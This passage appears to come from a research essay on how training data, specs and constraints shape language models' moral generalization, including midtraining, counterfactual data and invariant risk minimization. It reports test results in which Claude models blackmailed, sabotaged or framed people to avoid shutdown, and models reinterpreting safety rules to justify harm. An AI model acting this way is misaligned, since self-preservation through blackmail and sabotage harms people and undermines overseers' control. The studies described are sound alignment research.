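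The researchers compared their method with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that reasoning models give safer answers when they can read a safety policy, but that including a full policy with every request makes the input very long. In deliberative alignment, the developer therefore shows the model the policy only while producing the training data. The model works out which parts apply to a request, writes down its reasoning and answers. The developer then trains it on the reasoning and answer with the policy removed, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy unprompted. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply. Deliberative alignment puts the reasons into the training examples, while model spec midtraining puts them into documents that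 the model reads before its training examples.

| Training | Misaligned, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training from the researchers | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these last figures. With midtraining, the same result also took 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and the type of example. On Qwen3, however, training on enough examples with written reasoning did as well as the combined method. The figures for both were then near zero, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

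This result has held up better than the one about cheese. Baines and colleagues tested the models Li and colleagues had released and got similar figures. When they trained Qwen2.5 themselves, it misbehaved 6% of the time with midtraining and 44% without it.

Practice cases, like documents, can be an effective way to use a spec. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a newer Qwen model write difficult practice cases from a spec, along with criteria for judging the answers, and then trained it on its best answers. The model's rate of agentic misalignment fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, compared with 11.6% for their version of deliberative alignment. Deliberative alignment did much better here than on Qwen2.5, which suggests that its success depends a good deal on the model and the practice cases. Midtraining's advantage over it may also be smaller on other models.

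### Rules, reasons and more rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude favours explained values over unexplained rules because a model that understands a rule's purpose should handle cases the rule does not cover. One could equally argue that explanations are vague, and that a model needs more rules so that fewer cases are left uncovered. Li and colleagues tested both ideas using three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules to match the second's length. The researchers trained Qwen models on equal amounts of text about each spec.

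Both additions reduced misalignment. They differed most clearly in their effect on "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A person can misuse a rule in the same way, and knowing the rule's purpose makes this harder to do in good faith.

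The experiment doesn't settle the dispute between generalists and particularists, because all three specs are finite texts made up of general statements. For example, "Do not deceive the people you work for, because they need accurate information to correct your mistakes" contains a principle and another principle that supports it. The experiment does show that explaining a rule can sometimes do more good than using the same amount of text to add subrules. But it covers five rules and one family of tests, and subrules might do better where the right answer depends on convention, as with many legal deadlines.

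Rules also have advantages that such an experiment cannot measure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit rules partly because outsiders can use them to tell whether a surprising answer is intended or a mistake, and can then object to the rule. If a model's only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing definite to argue about. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another, so a more capable model would still need guidance. But it compares its spec to a constitution that needs case law for unforeseen situations, and it doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules with judgment, but differ in how much they rely on each.

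### Putting the reasons into the examples

Anthropic had a practical reason to study agentic misalignment, since its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company tried. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three.

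They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Although every transcript showed the right behaviour, the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts behaved no better, but it more often explained why it would not take the opportunity. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

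Underspecification offers a natural explanation. A transcript in which an assistant does not sabotage its rival is consistent with a model that rejects sabotage, one that ignores any email unrelated to its task, or one that would sabotage the rival if the benefit were larger. If the assistant gives honesty as its reason, that counts against the last two. It does not rule them out, because a model can learn to state a reason without being guided by it, but the fall from 15% to 3% suggests that the stated reasons did influence behaviour.

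In the most efficient training set, users face ethical difficulties and ask for advice, while the assistant faces no temptations itself. In one conversation, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity wants to let automatic defences act more widely without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. An earlier automatic response had cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why the earlier accident matters, and suggests letting the system take easily reversible steps by itself while people approve the rest.

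Three million tokens of such advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples of resisting temptation. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognize one kind of test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution more closely. When the researchers left this step out, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as before training.

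Stated reasons had a similar benefit for verdicts about everyday morality. In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to judge whether a reply in a conversation was morally acceptable. Some models learned from verdicts alone, some from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and some from explanations that went from the act to its consequences, then to a moral concern such as care or fairness, and finally to the verdict. Models trained on these explanations were right about 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% for those trained on ordinary reasoning. Models trained on verdicts alone did much worse, some of them worse than guessing, so comparing against them probably exaggerates the benefit. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, and the researchers kept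 only cases on which all the annotators agreed. The reasons therefore helped with familiar, uncontroversial cases, which are much easier to judge than the case of the stolen book.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues also suggest why the older model misbehaved. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools and did not act on its own. They think that when a situation is too different from this training, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which they call its pretraining prior. An email account full of secrets and a threat of replacement resemble the opening of a thriller. In the science fiction in the pretraining data, an AI in that position often turns on its makers, so the model would continue the story the same way.

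Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to that character. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other kinds of misbehaviour tested. A larger collection that combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Even adding descriptions of unnecessary tools to ordinary safety conversations helped a little, perhaps because it made the training more like situations in which the model takes actions.

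The hypothesis fits these results well, but the case against rival explanations is weaker. One such explanation is that training for skills such as coding had taught the model to pursue goals ruthlessly. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this partly because models became better behaved during further reinforcement learning. But that training used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about what training on coding tasks would do. They also caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

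If the hypothesis is right, the bias that settles new cases comes partly from the texts the model was trained on, not just from the random seed. When the examples about borrowed books do not cover a theft, the model's verdict may depend on what usually happens to thieves and libraries in fiction, reporting and court judgments. That verdict might often be sensible, but a developer who relies on it is relying on texts that nobody chose as moral guidance.

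### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI had reported a less encouraging result two months before Anthropic. It built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Adding articles and stories about AIs that behave well in difficult situations reduced the share of misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. Both models then went through the same further training, which included safety examples. When they were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share was 34% for the model trained without the added documents and 9% for the model trained with them.

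Tomek Korbak and others used the same documents in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AIs, another on a similar amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

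On the multiple-choice questions, the copies came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. On more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. All three averaged about the same on tests in which they acted on their own. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. OpenAI suggests that any documents about misalignment may make the problem more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour. Similarly, Tice and colleagues had found that their model that read about bad AIs behaved better after further training than the one with no added documents.

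| Study | Documents | Training after the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs behaving well in dilemmas | Conversations and preference tuning, with safety examples | Large gain on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same documents | Reasoning training without safety examples | Small gain on those questions, no consistent gain when models act |
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a spec | Examples that follow the spec | Large gain when models act |
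| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | General conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Gain when models act, which lasted through that learning |

These results conflict less than they seem. Li and colleagues claim that documents change what a model learns from examples of good behaviour. OpenAI did not train its models on such examples, so its study could not test that claim. The documents also differed, since a story in which an AI chooses honesty need not explain a general value the way a spec does. OpenAI mentions documents about a model's spec as a possible next step.

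How long the effect lasts is still disputed. Anthropic found that it survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI found that it mostly faded during reinforcement learning aimed at solving problems. Developers now do a great deal of problem-solving training, so OpenAI's result may be the better guide to what happens when later training doesn't reinforce the documents. No one has published a comparison that gives one model the same documents and then each kind of training in turn.

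### When the examples point the other way

The most demanding test since then comes from Baines and colleagues, who invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They gave some models documents in which clerks follow a charter that shares out work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions price. They gave the others documents in which clerks hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest. The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights.

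In later tests where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, GLM followed the documents it had read. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. This repeats the cheese result more cleanly and on a much larger model. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's, the model that had read about the charter chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time.

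This result surprised Baines and colleagues, but it is roughly what a good learner should do. The other 98% of the assignments fit both rules, so they don't favour the charter over profit. If a learner expects one label in ten to be wrong, each conflicting assignment is at least nine times as likely under the profit rule as under the charter. Together, the 164 conflicting assignments favour profit by at least 9¹⁶⁴ to 1, a number with 157 digits. The documents can determine which rule the model learns when the examples fit both, but a few conflicting examples can override them. This is dangerous for a developer because those few examples may be mistakes. If 2% of the cases about borrowed books came from careless labellers who returned stolen books to the thief, a good explanation of ownership might not stop the model from learning the wrong rule.

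Explanations offer more protection when most of the examples support them. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good examples with bad ones in their version of the agentic misalignment experiment. Qwen2.5 then misbehaved 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. With 20% bad examples, midtraining no longer kept the rate below its level before any alignment training.

They also tested whether a model would follow parts of the charter that it had read about but never seen in the fine-tuning assignments. Reading the charter raised the rate at which GLM followed these clauses from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a smaller model from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without worked examples, and reinforcement learning also reduced it. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. A bias towards simplicity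 may have contributed, because picking the lowest price is a much simpler rule than applying the charter.

Most of these experiments used a single seed and an artificial task, and AI companies may have better methods that they have not published. But other teams have also found midtraining unreliable. Google DeepMind researchers who adapted it for Gemini 3 Flash spent many weeks without success before it improved results on most of their tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that worked on a model with 120 billion weights but not reliably on a smaller or a larger one.

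### How much the text settles

When documents about a spec change what a model learns, a text that people can read partly determines how the model handles new cases. This is an improvement on leaving those cases to the random seed. Before training the cheese model, a developer could have predicted from the affordability spec that it would probably prefer the bus to a taxi. Anyone who disliked this could have objected to the value itself, which they couldn't do with a seed. Being able to make such predictions and objections is among the things people wanted from a moral code.

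Training a network on a written code still does not make the network's decisions follow from the code, even when the code is complete. The trading charter shows this especially well because, unlike any moral spec, it is a code in the strict sense. It lists the qualifications a crew needs and a fixed order of tie-breakers, which together pick out exactly one crew whenever at least one qualifies. A clerk with no moral sense could apply it, and a developer who wanted only that could write a short program to do it perfectly. Yet GLM, after training on a vast number of documents about the charter, followed the clauses it had not practised only about half the time.

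Moral specs, by contrast, leave most cases open, and their best results come in situations they do not describe. Claude's constitution does not directly mention the scenarios in the blackmail tests, so a model that behaves better in them after reading about the constitution has had to extend it. McDowell's pupils similarly hear some talk about why an act is right and then go on to new cases by themselves. Their ability to do so does not come from the talk. A language model presumably gets this ability from pretraining, where it learned how people usually apply words such as "honest" and "harm".

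A developer can also try adding instructions on how to interpret the spec. The Google DeepMind researchers had the most success with a document that explained how to balance the model's traits and when not to act on them, although they did not test the effect of this explanation separately. Their early attempts, which generated documents from a short list of traits, had failed, and they suspect that such documents teach a model to force the traits into situations where they do not fit. They had a related problem when they used example conversations to teach a model to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" An instruction about when a request counts as unclear might help, but the model would have to interpret that instruction as well. McDowell took this regress from Wittgenstein. In practice it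 ends only because the model, like the pupil, at some point applies the words as people do without being told how.

The *SIGMA* experiments suggest how much the effect of training on a spec depends on interpretation. When the researchers rewarded a model only for complying with the spec in general, it carried out harmful requests slightly more than before training, and its harm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When they also rewarded it for meeting criteria specific to each practice case, the score was 14.9. The model had written those criteria itself by working out what the spec implied in each situation. Disagreements among twelve models had already exposed ambiguities in OpenAI's spec, and here too a different model might have written different criteria from the same spec, which could have led to different training.

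For the borrowed books, a developer might write, "Return things to their rightful owner, because it is for the owner to decide what happens to them." This gives a good answer about the stolen book. But the owner of the novel begged you last week to keep it until after her exams, and now she is asking for it back. The stated reason supports respecting her decision, but it doesn't settle whether to follow the one she made last week or the one she is making today. The developer could add text to address this, but that text would also need interpreting.

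A developer also can't tell from the spec which answer the trained model will give. Documents about misbehaving AIs sometimes improved behaviour, and models that endorsed the charter in conversation did not follow it when carrying out tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and that deliberative alignment does not fully solve this. The remaining influence of the seed is largely unmeasured. Li and colleagues' average over four seeds shows that their documents lowered the overall rate of misconduct, but two models that each misbehave 5% of the time could do so in entirely different situations. To learn whether the explanation of ownership had settled the case of the novel, someone would have to train several models on that explanation and ask each about the exams.

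## Whether invariances and counterfactual examples can close the gap

Developers can restrict the learned function more directly than by giving explanations, which a model has to interpret before they can affect its verdicts. They can add pairs of cases that differ in one feature, labelled to show whether that feature matters. They can penalize the model in training whenever its answer depends on a feature that should make no difference. They can also gather cases from several sources and look for patterns that hold in all of them. Each method supplies information that the original examples lacked, so somebody has to decide what to supply.

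### Fixing the two weights

In the two-weight model of promises and harm, the training data require only that *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. Adding one labelled example of a harmless broken promise, (1, 0), determines both weights. The model's score for this case is *w*₁, so the weights must be 1 and 0 if the label is "wrong", and 0 and 1 if it is "not wrong", regardless of the seed.

An invariance penalty can do the same without a new label. For each training case *x*, let *x*′ be the same case with the harm added or removed. The developer adds to the loss

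λ · average of (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′))²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing the harm changes the score by *w*₂, so here the penalty is λ*w*₂². Only the weights (1, 0) make both the ordinary loss and the penalty zero.

| What the developer adds | Weights that still fit | Score for a harmless broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any that sum to 1 | Anything |
| A rule that neither feature can count in an act's favour | Those that sum to 1, with neither below 0 | Between 0 and 1 |
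| The label "wrong" for a harmless broken promise | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A penalty for responding to harm | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A second source with the same two kinds of case | Any that sum to 1 | Anything |

The label and the penalty produce the same weights, but the label commits the developer to a verdict on one kind of act, while the penalty commits them to the principle that harm never affects whether an act is wrong, which almost nobody believes.

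The label for the harmless broken promise also gives harm without a broken promise a score of 0, so the model classifies such harm as acceptable. This happens because the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If a developer labels both kinds of act wrong, each weight has to be 1, and an act with both features then scores 2 instead of 1. A model with a third weight for the combination, *w*₃*x*₁*x*₂, can fit all three labels with weights of 1, 1 and −1. But in that model, a label for the harmless broken promise doesn't determine the verdict on harm without a broken promise. The single label closed the gap only because the simpler model had no term for the combination.

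### Counterfactual pairs

Pairs that differ in one respect are called counterfactual data, and the method became popular through work on film reviews. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to make negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative, without unnecessary changes. A small network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of new original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones. In the original reviews, a film's genre helped predict whether the review was positive. The edits broke that link by changing the opinion but not the genre.

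The edited test reviews came from the same group of editors as the edited training reviews, so the 92.0% is still held-out performance on a familiar source. A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), reports that models trained this way also appear to do better on text from other sources. Later results were mixed, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why. If an editor changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking" so that it contradicts a description of a meal, the model learns that verbs matter. But since the number of children never changes in such pairs, the model may also learn that numbers don't matter, and then miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating".

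Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than editing none. They found the same effect in real data. A language model trained on pairs in which editors had inserted words got 79% of new insertions right but only 55% of edits involving negation, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples got 69% of the negation edits right. In a second data set, however, pairs in which editors replaced single words improved accuracy on every kind of edit the researchers tested. Training on a greater variety of edits also helped.

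People who edit moral examples could easily fall into the same habit. If they always make a wrong act acceptable by adding that the other person agreed to it, a network may learn to classify acts only by whether the other person agreed. It would then classify admiring someone's garden from the street as wrong, because the owner never agreed to it.

Even a careful editor has to choose what to change. When two workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average, and by 16% for the longest reviews. In the stolen book case, one editor might write that the friend had bought the book from the library, and another that the library had thrown it away. Both changes make it right to return the book to the friend, but a model would learn something about sales from the first and something about abandoned property from the second.

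Each of these edits cost 65 cents and took about five minutes. Language models can now write them far more cheaply. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly revises its edits in response to feedback. The revised edits changed the label nearly twice as often as edits written in one attempt, though the edited texts were slightly less similar to the originals. It is usually obvious whether an edit to a film review has worked, but whoever checks an edit to a new moral case must already know the right verdict.

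Little published work seems to use counterfactual pairs to teach language models moral judgments. The nearest evidence comes from Baines and colleagues' trading clerks, where a few assignments in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to different decisions changed which rule a large model followed. But someone has to think of both rules before writing a case that separates them, and how far the model generalizes from these cases still depends on its inductive bias.

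### Constraints on the whole function

A developer who already knows that a feature should be irrelevant can state this once for all cases. One method is to copy each training example, change the feature and keep the label. Kaushik and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with gender, turning "the doctor ran because he is late" into "the doctor ran because she is late". An invariance penalty has much the same purpose. The irrelevant sad stories that shifted models' moral verdicts would be an obvious target for either method.

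Other features should matter, but only in one direction. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write this as

*f*(*x*, *z* + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *x*, every *z* and every δ > 0,

where *z* is the feature in question and *x* is everything else about the case. This is a shape constraint, because it restricts the shape of the function without fixing its values. They compare such constraints to Ross's list of considerations that always carry some weight.

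Wang and Gupta's example is a neural network that predicts from grades and an entrance test whether law students will pass the bar exam. It was trained on data from 19,064 students, yet at one test score it gave students with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. If a law school used these predictions for admissions, better grades would hurt some applicants' chances. Wang and Gupta also trained a simpler type of model with and without the constraint that better grades and test scores can never count against anyone. Its test accuracy was 94.97% with the constraint and 94.89% without it, so ordinary testing detected no loss of accuracy from the constraint.

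*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration that experts can settle what data leave open. The researchers used records of 85,432 people to predict whether prostate cancer patients would be alive ten years after treatment. An ordinary model sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, with everything else held fixed. The researchers asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival, and where most of them agreed on a direction, discussed the feature further with a clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which an increase should only ever lower the predicted chance of survival, and trained a second model with those constraints.

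Both models scored 0.77 on a standard measure, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. Yet they gave noticeably different predictions for individual patients. The researchers then repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 sets of each size. The clinicians' constraints improved performance with sets of 100 or 200 patients and made no difference with larger ones. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the training sets grew, then levelled off without disappearing, so more data of the same kind did not fully replace the clinicians' constraints.

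When the researchers imposed constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge, performance fell, so the data could expose a bad constraint even though they left some things open. This check works because patients live or die regardless of what their doctors believe. Moral labels can't provide the same check when the labellers share a prejudice with the people who write the constraints.

A constraint on individual comparisons also leaves much undecided. Wang and Gupta imagine a college that never scores a poorer applicant below a richer one who spends the same number of hours on extracurricular activities. Richer applicants may still get higher scores on average if they have more time for those activities. The constraint does not settle whether that is fair, which is a separate moral question.

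### Learning what stays stable

Often nobody knows in advance which features should be irrelevant. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to discover them. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network may learn to recognize grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and the cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from the other. The link between cows and grass varies between countries, which suggests that it is accidental. Ordinary training mixes all the photographs together and so loses this evidence.

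Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the sources, called environments, separate. One part of the model, Φ, turns each input into a set of features, and another part, *h*, turns the features into an answer. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment *e*, the aim is to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(*h* ∘ Φ), provided that no other *h* would do better with Φ in any single environment.

In other words, the features must mean the same thing everywhere. This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice researchers minimize

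Σₑ [Rᵉ(*f*) + λ · *g*ₑ²],

where *f* is the whole model and *g*ₑ is the rate at which the loss in environment *e* would change if all of the model's scores were scaled up slightly. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training.

Suppose a developer collects moral judgments from two online forums. Swearing in a description agrees with the label "wrong" 90% of the time in the first forum and 80% in the second, while a broken promise agrees with it 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training produces a model that relies heavily on swearing, because it is the better predictor. That model should be more confident in the first forum than in the second, so no single scale for its output suits both, and the penalty is positive. With a large enough penalty weight λ, training instead produces a model that relies on the broken promise.

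Arjovsky and colleagues tested the same arrangement with handwritten digits. They coloured the digits so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments, then reversed the link between colour and label in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 17.1% of the test digits correctly, and one trained with IRM classified 66.9% correctly. A perfect model that ignored colour would have reached 75%.

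Invariant risk minimization did not live up to its early promise. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that in a natural linear model the method needs more environments than there are features whose link with the label varies. With twenty such features, it needs at least twenty-one environments. For more flexible models, they show that a solution can look nearly perfect in training and still rely on the unstable features in cases that differ enough from the training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that there can be several stable solutions, and that the method may select one that does worse in new environments.

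Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven collections of images. No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. IRM averaged 66.0% and ordinary training 67.0%. On the coloured digits, the two were nearly equal when the researchers chose settings such as λ using data from the training environments. IRM did better, with 70.2% against 58.5%, only when they chose the settings using the test environment, which a developer facing truly new cases could not do.

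Recent work on text is more encouraging, at least when researchers design the environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built shortcuts into three text collections in three ways and reversed them in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by between 7 and 58 percentage points. It also lost between 2 and 12 points on ordinary held-out data, because it did not use shortcuts that still worked there.

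The researchers also predicted people's professions from real biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. When the test reversed the stereotype, average accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with invariant risk minimization (IRM). This is probably the closest result to a moral application, since there seems to be no published test of IRM on moral judgments. The researchers trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, so they don't know whether the benefit would survive full fine-tuning. They also confirm that IRM reduces to ordinary training when the environments do not differ.

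That rules it out for the promise example. If every source contains only harmful broken promises and acts with neither feature, any two weights that sum to 1 fit every source perfectly and incur no penalty. The same is true of the borrowed books if every lender is also the owner.

Choosing the environments also involves moral judgment. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating social groups as environments, so that a model learns to treat people in a way that suits every group equally well. But if all the groups share a prejudice, it is stable across environments and the method keeps it. The method may also discard loyalty if one group cares about it more than another does, even though their disagreement does not show that loyalty is irrelevant. The developer in effect assumes that only considerations with the same force everywhere count, an assumption to which particularists have a well-known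 objection.

### Reasons that change sides

On the holist view of reasons, how much a feature counts as a reason depends on its context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark, where the humour is often a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, the humour may be no reason to make it, and the offence is then a defeater. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler, because the humour would not count without it. An overly sombre mood can be an intensifier, which makes the humour count for more.

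A shape constraint on humour would require that making a remark funnier never makes it worse. A holist should reject this constraint, but may accept others. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some features always count the same way. A developer therefore cannot use holism to decide which constraints are safe, and has to consider each feature separately.

Some philosophers reply that the real reason is the combination of the remark being funny, inoffensive and welcome, and that this combination always counts in favour. A developer could impose the constraint on the combination instead. But a critic worries that the same combination will seldom occur twice. Each condition a developer adds therefore makes the constraint safer but reduces the number of cases it helps to settle.

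Dancy also objects that even if features did change their force in a finite pattern, the principles describing that pattern would be "cosmic accidents". If so, a constraint that had held in every known case would give no assurance about a new kind of case. Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that malicious pleasures are not good.

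Invariant risk minimization has particular trouble with enablers. The costumed dance for aged parents, which counts as filial piety in one society, may mean nothing in another, so its link with praise varies and the method tends to discard it. The model could keep the feature by combining it with the setting, as "dancing for one's parents where people see this as devotion". But if the inputs reveal which source a case comes from, the model can also keep a bad shortcut by combining it with the source, as "swearing, in the first forum". That combination occurs in only one environment, so the data do not show it to be unstable. The statistics alone do not distinguish a reason that depends on context from an accidental correlation in one data set.

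### Exceptions to an invariance

Even an invariance that seems as safe as "the victim's race never matters" fails in some cases. It is right about an ordinary theft or assault, where a model that violated it would be seriously unjust. But suppose a city sets up a fund for families whom its officials once refused housing because they were Black. Whether a claimant's family was Black now matters to whether it is wrong to turn the claim down. Race can also determine whether a remark is a racial insult or merely puzzling.

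One can reply that past discrimination is what matters in the housing case, and that race is only evidence of it. This reply works if the description of the case includes that history. Many descriptions won't, and a network that has to ignore race will then treat a descendant of the excluded families the same as anyone else. The developer could add an exception for redress, and later another for insults, just as the rule about returning borrowed books gained exceptions. But writing each exception again takes moral judgment.

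Wang and Gupta draw a related contrast between some fairness requirements, which demand that a model treat two cases the same, and principles such as "favour the less fortunate", which demand that it treat them differently in a particular direction. If a developer requires the model to treat people the same regardless of income, it cannot favour those with lower incomes. The mathematics does not determine which requirement is right for awarding scholarships and which for setting parking fines.

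### How many pairs would be enough

Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because they do not impose a general rule. One pair can show that race matters in the housing fund case, and another that it does not matter in the assault case. Pairs are also compatible with holism, since the same change can have opposite labels in different settings.

Counterfactual examples do not show why a change matters. If a joke is fine before a friendly audience and wrong before a hostile one, the pair shows that the audience makes a difference, but not whether the audience is itself a reason or an enabler that lets the humour count as one. A network could learn to give the right verdict on both cases without representing that distinction.

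The number of labels a developer needs depends on how strong a form of holism is true. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features describe every case completely, and that a model gives each case a score. If each feature always contributes the same amount, 21 well-chosen labelled cases determine the whole function, one for the starting score and one for each feature. If any two features can also change each other's contributions, the 190 possible pairs raise the total to 211. If every combination of features can have its own effect on the score, the developer needs a label for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible cases.

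A moderate holist could therefore be optimistic. If features alter each other's force only in small groups, a few hundred or a few thousand labels might be enough, and the resulting function would be a kind of finite code. But the calculation assumes that someone has already listed the twenty features, and McDowell would deny that any such list is complete.

The borrowed novel shows how a new feature can turn up. A developer could label the case "keep it for now" when the owner asks for her novel back during her exams, and "return it" when she asks afterwards. This settles what the earlier explanation of ownership left open, at least for cases like these two. But she might ask for the novel during her exams because one of them is about it. Neither labelled version covers that request, so the network's response depends on the connection it learned between the exams and returning the novel.
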